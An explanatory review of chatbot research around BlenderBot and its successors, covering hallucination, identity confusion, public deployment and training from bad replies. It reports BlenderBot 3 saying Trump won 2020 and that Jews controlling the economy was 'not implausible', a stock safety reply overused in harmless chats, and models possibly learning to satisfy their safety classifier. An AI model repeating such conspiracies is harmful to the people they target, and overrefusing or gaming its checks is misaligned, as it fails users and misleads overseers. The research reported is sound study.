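Some of SeeKeR's mistakes came from its sources. It gave the film director Wong Kar-wai's birth year as 1956, as IMDb did, while Wikipedia gave 1958. It credited the critic Terry Teachout with *The New Jim Crow*, a book by Michelle Alexander, because the page it had retrieved mentioned both authors. It could also recite facts to someone who wanted a conversation, or keep talking about chess to someone who had lost interest. Even so, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3* lists SeeKeR among the work on which the 2022 chatbot depends.

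### Mistaken identity

A chatbot can also get facts about the conversation wrong. If someone says they are a software engineer, it may claim to be one too. *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in LIGHT, the group's fantasy game, where every speaker has an assigned character. In one exchange, a model playing a guest meets a thief and says that it is the thief and has come to steal.

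The researchers trained BlenderBot on LIGHT and had crowdworkers mark its mistakes in 100 conversations. It confused its identity in 6.45% of its replies, and these mistakes affected 35.1% of conversations. The model could read only the last 128 tokens, so its character description was cut off as a conversation went on. Extending the limit to 1,024 tokens, enough to hold everything, did not help, and the model confused its identity in 7.35% of replies. As with the song and the book, the model did not always use the right information when it was available.

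Two methods worked. One changed the model so that, as it wrote each word, it processed its character's description and the two speakers' names again, separately from the rest of the conversation. In the other, the model drafted several replies, and a classifier trained to recognize who was speaking picked the one most in character. Together, the two methods reduced mistaken identity by about 65%, to 2.23% of replies, and raised the engagingness rating from 4.04 to 4.24 out of 5.

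Changes to training were less successful. Penalizing the model for words that sounded like the wrong character made mistakes more common, as did training it to name the speaker as well as reply. The second result is odd, because the model learned to pick the right speaker from 427 characters 87% of the time. It evidently didn't use this ability when writing replies.

Even with the best method, the model mistook its identity in 14.7% of conversations, compared with 5% for people playing the same game. Shuster and colleagues left open how to train a model to stay in character without a second system to check it.

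### Hallucination with search in 2026

Chatbots with web search can now answer nearly all simple factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test with short, undisputed answers. About 3% of the test's questions or answers are faulty, so there is little room left for improvement.

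Chatbots still invent facts in longer conversations on specialized subjects. *HalluHard* starts each conversation with one of 950 questions about law, medicine, research or programming, and another model generates follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge checks the claim against the full source. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The best system tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time, and about 60% without search.

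These rates are not comparable with those from 2021, because the questions are much harder and a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a failure. The judge's verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

Fan and colleagues found errors like those described in the group's papers. Models often cited a suitable source and then invented details that it didn't contain. One model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper restricts it to questions whose answers don't change. Hallucinations also became more common later in a conversation, as models built on their own earlier mistakes.

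## What happened when the chatbots met the public and learned from it?

The first BlenderBot was trained on Reddit discussions and then on conversations between paid crowdworkers. Crowdworkers follow a researcher's instructions, so they may not discuss the topics other people would choose, and each conversation costs money. From 2020 the group also collected conversations from people who used a chatbot because they wanted to.

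### Learning from players in LIGHT

In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) put the fantasy game LIGHT online for anyone to play free. A player and a model each received a character and a location, then exchanged six lines each. A second model awarded the player stars for lines that suited the character. The player could then start another conversation or leave.

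The researchers assumed that an engaged player would respond sensibly even to a model's mistakes, so they used the players' lines as examples of what a model should say. They retrained the models on these lines, put the new models into the game and collected more lines. In the first round, the LIGHT conversations used for training came only from crowdworkers. The second and third rounds added about 51,000 and 180,000 examples from players. On conversations from the game, the models' accuracy at picking the real next line from 20 candidates rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then to 87.6%.

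By the time the researchers froze the dataset, 13,188 people had played. The players were unpaid, but advertising the game cost about a fifth as much per line as crowdworker data. The models also learned more from the players' lines, reaching 83.6% accuracy compared with 80.6% for the same amount of crowdworker data. However, the test conversations came from the game, which favoured models trained on players' lines. On crowdworkers' conversations in unfamiliar locations, the three rounds raised accuracy only from 82.4% to 83.5%.

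The researchers also measured how often players went on to another conversation. Training on players' lines raised this rate by 1.3 percentage points, but using a larger model lowered it by 3.2. In a follow-up test, crowdworkers found that the larger model confused its identity or location less often than the smaller one (5.3% of lines against 9.1%) but was more often repetitive or boring (5.3% against 2.1%). Dullness apparently bothered players more than mistakes did, so training a system only on how long people stay could leave its errors uncorrected.

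The game used only retrieval models so that the researchers could check every possible reply for offensive language in advance. They could not do this for BlenderBot 3, which wrote its own replies.

### How BlenderBot 3 worked

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Meta AI's technical report on the chatbot, with Shuster as first author, describes versions with 3 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is a further-trained version of OPT. As in SeeKeR, a single model performs several tasks in turn:

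1. It decides whether the reply needs an internet search or a note from its long-term memory.
2. For a search, it writes a query for the search engine Mojeek and extracts useful text from the results.
3. For a memory, it picks a stored note. If someone has said "my cat is black", the note might read "I have a black cat."
4. If it needs neither, it picks out something already mentioned in the conversation to focus on.
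5. It writes the reply, using the conversation and the results of the earlier steps.

Crowdworkers gave the largest version of BlenderBot 3 an overall rating of 4.45 out of 5, compared with 4.11 for BlenderBot 2. They judged 46.4% of its replies knowledgeable and 2.1% factually incorrect, compared with 22.9% and 3.1% for BlenderBot 2. Meta announced that BlenderBot 3 made 47% fewer factual errors than BlenderBot 2, but in these ratings the reduction was about a third. The first BlenderBot rarely mentioned facts but had the highest share of engaging replies, at 93.9% compared with 88.1% for BlenderBot 3.

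Each of the chatbot's messages had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. After a thumbs-down, the user could say whether the message was off-topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or bad in some other way. The chatbot then apologized and sometimes asked what it could have done better. The researchers planned to retrain the model on large batches of this feedback. The model did not change while people were talking to it.

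A separate classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If either check found a problem, the chatbot changed the subject. It also had prepared messages for topics such as self-harm and Covid.

Hostile users could also corrupt the feedback, for example by approving offensive replies. To find them, the researchers trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the labels in the rest, and looked for users whose labels often differed from the predictions. They tested this on a dataset in which half the users were "trolls". Ordinary training produced an error rate of 31%. Removing both suspicious users and suspicious individual examples reduced it to 12%, close to the 8% when the researchers used the correct answers to identify and remove every troll.

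### The offensive replies and Meta's response

Journalists found serious failures within days. Bloomberg News' *Meta's AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) reported that the chatbot claimed Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. According to The Jewish Star, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting, the chatbot also said it was "not implausible" that Jews controlled the economy. Thorbecke's *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive* (2022) reported that the chatbot described itself as "alive" and "human". The Conversation quoted the chatbot on Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg: "His company exploits people for money and he doesn't care."

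Bloomberg compared BlenderBot 3 to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline within 48 hours in 2016. Meta left BlenderBot 3 running, and the technology writer John Gruber objected. Gruber (2022) published his own exchange with it, in which it generated the claim that Trump had won in 2020 "but only because of voter fraud".

BlenderBot 3 did not retrain during conversations, so hostile users could not have taught it these claims over its first weekend. The claims must have come from its training text, from web pages it found or from the way people questioned it. The comparison with Tay can therefore mislead, and the failures are harder to blame on the public.

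Joelle Pineau, then managing director of Fundamental AI Research at Meta, replied in a note that the company added to its launch post. In that post, Meta AI (2022) calls the offensive replies "painful" to see but says public demonstrations are necessary for building robust chatbots. Pineau reported that the company had already collected 70,000 conversations. Users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. She said users had to be over 18, accept that the chatbot might make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke such statements deliberately.

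A rate of 0.11% is about 290 messages, but users don't flag everything they find offensive. When crowdworkers later judged a sample of messages from the first three and a half months, they found 1.1% inappropriate, while users had flagged only 0.1%. Users' flags were also unreliable. Of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate, crowdworkers rated 45.8% "good". The low flag rate supports Meta's claim that most conversations were inoffensive, but it understates how often the chatbot said something inappropriate.

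Shuster and his co-authors had argued for public release in the technical report, before the criticism began. They wrote that conversations people are paid to have may not reflect what people want to talk about, and that a deployed model can cause unexpected harms, so real conversations are perhaps the best test of safety. They also promised to publish the conversations and feedback, because outside researchers could not study or improve most comparable systems.

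The strongest objection to the case for release is that some of the failures were predictable. Before launch, the researchers tested the largest model without its filters on hostile, unsafe prompts. At least one of three automatic tools flagged 27.8% of its replies, compared with 16.1% for the first BlenderBot. Users' consent also doesn't cover everyone affected. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 278* lists Jewish people, as well as the chatbot's users, among those allegedly harmed. The argument for release is stronger for harms that researchers can't anticipate than for ones they have already measured. It also depends on whether they publish the data and use it to make later models safer.

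### Three ways to learn from bad replies

Ordinary training teaches a language model to imitate text, so it can't directly use examples of what not to say. In 2022, Shuster co-authored three papers on how to use them.

**Director.** Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a language model a second output layer, or "head". The usual head estimates how likely each token is to come next. The second estimates whether each token would make the text desirable, and learns this from examples labelled good or bad. The model combines the two:

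P(next token) = (1/Z) × P_LM(token) × P_class(desirable)^γ

Here γ sets how much the second head counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the first head gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 and "friend" 0.4, while the second gives them desirability scores of 0.1 and 0.9. With γ = 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the model chooses "friend" 86% of the time.

Earlier methods steered the language model with a separate classifier, which made them several times slower, but Director's two heads share nearly all of their computation. Human judges rated 107 of Director's 150 replies to toxic prompts safe (71%), compared with 54 for the ordinary model. An automatic classifier rated about 90% of Director's replies safe on the full test.

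Meta's launch post says BlenderBot 3 combined SeeKeR and Director, but according to the technical report, the released version did not yet use Director.

**CRINGE.** Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, changed the training objective instead of the model. For each token in a bad reply, the method takes the model's highest-scoring alternatives and samples one, favouring the likelier ones. It then compares the two scores:

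loss = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

Training reduces the loss by lowering the bad token's score, s⁻, relative to the alternative's score, s⁺.

Take the two-token bad reply "You idiot":

- For "You", suppose the score is 2 and the sampled alternative, "Sorry", scores 3. The loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31. The model already prefers the alternative, so training changes little.
- For "idiot", suppose the score is 4 and the alternative, "seem", scores 2. The loss is log(1 + e²) ≈ 2.13, so training pushes much harder. If the scores later become 1 and 3, the loss falls to about 0.13.

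The model also still trains on good replies in the usual way. It can then write new replies, which a classifier labels good or bad for another round of training. On toxic prompts, the share of replies classified as safe rose from 59.4% for the original model to 94.5% after one round and 99.9% with further training. The same classifier labelled the training replies and scored the test, so the model may partly have learned to write replies that this classifier labels safe. Adolphs and colleagues found a similar improvement when they tested with a different tool, Perspective API.

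Juicer, described in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), uses users' corrections to learn how to fix a chatbot's other bad replies. A model can't learn what a better reply would have been from a penalty alone, but users sometimes provide one. In one example, a chatbot abruptly abandons a conversation about fruit. The user suggests returning to the subject, perhaps to talk about fruit drinks, and supplies a better reply about liking watermelons and how great they taste in drinks.

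It first trains two models on a limited set of human labels and corrections. One predicts whether a reply satisfied the user, and the other rewrites bad replies using the user's comments. The first model then labels the remaining replies, and the second corrects the bad ones. Finally, the chatbot trains on the good and corrected replies.

This raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies, as judged by crowdworkers in conversation, from 33.2% to 41.9%. Adding Director raised it to 45.5%.

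Juicer depends on users explaining what went wrong, which they always did in its training data. The satisfaction model's accuracy rose from about 75% to 95% when it was given the user's next message. On real conversations with BlenderBot 3, its accuracy was only 59.7% even with that message, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What BlenderBot 3's users taught it

By June 2023, the deployment had produced more than 353,000 conversations that users had agreed to share and 155,000 pieces of feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), which lists Shuster as last author, published this data and used it to train BlenderBot 3x.

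The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of conversations in the first three and a half months met this definition. Crowdworkers rated 83.1% of the chatbot's messages good but only 66.3% of the users'. The chatbot's messages were inappropriate 2.4% of the time in adversarial conversations and 0.6% of the time in the others.

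The method from LIGHT therefore failed with BlenderBot 3. When the researchers trained a small version of the chatbot to imitate its users, its share of good replies, as scored automatically, fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. LIGHT had given players a character and rewarded them for playing it well, whereas many people had come to the BlenderBot site to test or provoke the chatbot. Xu and colleagues noted that a small advertising trial before the launch and its press coverage had attracted far fewer hostile conversations.

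The free feedback was also less useful than paid labels. A classifier trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users matched crowdworkers' judgments 80.7% of the time. One trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels matched them 88.8% of the time, although testing against crowdworkers' judgments favoured it. Combining the two after removing unreliable users raised the figure to 89.2%.

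The researchers then had a classifier label the chatbot's messages and applied CRINGE for three rounds. In a test using conversations that had been safe until the chatbot's reply, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and 0.4% inappropriate, compared with 1.3%. Members of the public also gave BlenderBot 3x more thumbs-up and slightly fewer thumbs-down.

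Safety in hostile conversations needed separate training. The researchers tested several methods on the 3-billion-parameter version, using automatic classifiers to score the replies:

| Training | Good replies | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| With good and bad replies from the deployment | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Also with one stock reply for unsafe situations | 39.7% | 99.4% |
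| With varied stock replies instead | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| Also with examples of when not to use them | 90.4% | 99.6% |

Training on general feedback made the chatbot better but no safer. Giving it a stock reply that suggested changing the subject made it safe but nearly useless, because it used that reply in harmless conversations too. The researchers fixed this by having the reply mention the sensitive topic and using CRINGE to discourage such replies where they weren't needed. These results suggest that a chatbot can be both safe and good at conversation, but the safety classifier was itself trained on the deployment data, and people did not judge these replies.

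### Why engaged users give less feedback

The other 2023 paper, *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023), examined the website itself. Forty people chatted with BlenderBot 3 for 10 to 20 minutes, then answered questions. Half saw a simple, abstract face beside the conversation. Those who saw the face rated the chatbot's emotional awareness 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 among those who didn't, and its engagingness 3.8 compared with 3.2. Most participants didn't think the face had affected them. Both groups talked to the same chatbot, so ratings of a chatbot partly measure its presentation.

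Some participants did not want to interrupt a good conversation to rate a message. If this is common, users will give less feedback through a chatbot's buttons as it becomes more engaging. The evidence is mixed, because participants who saw the face said they were slightly more willing to give feedback, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Learning from ordinary conversations since 2025

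Later work learns from what users say next instead of relying on the buttons. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Weston is the last author, and Shuster is not among the authors. Users retried a request with some clarification or feedback in 26.5% of their messages, and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%.

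The first method resembles Juicer. A model rewrites its answer using the user's next message, then learns to prefer the new version. Juicer needed specially trained models to judge and correct replies, but general-purpose language models can now do much of this work. The second method covers requests that received no feedback. It summarizes a user's preferences from earlier conversations, generates 64 answers and has another model score them using those preferences. The chatbot then learns to prefer the best answer to the worst.

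Both methods outperformed the alternatives at following instructions and adapting to individual users. The first also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, using simulated users who pointed out mistakes in mathematics without correcting them. The WildChat experiments only approximated learning from live use, because the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from Meta's Llama model. The users had therefore complained about different answers from the ones the model revised.

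*WildReward* (2026) also trains models to judge answers from users' follow-up messages. Many of these messages are hard to interpret. A user who writes "Okay, next question" may be satisfied or may have given up, so the labelling instructions treat the message as neutral unless the answer was clearly good or bad.
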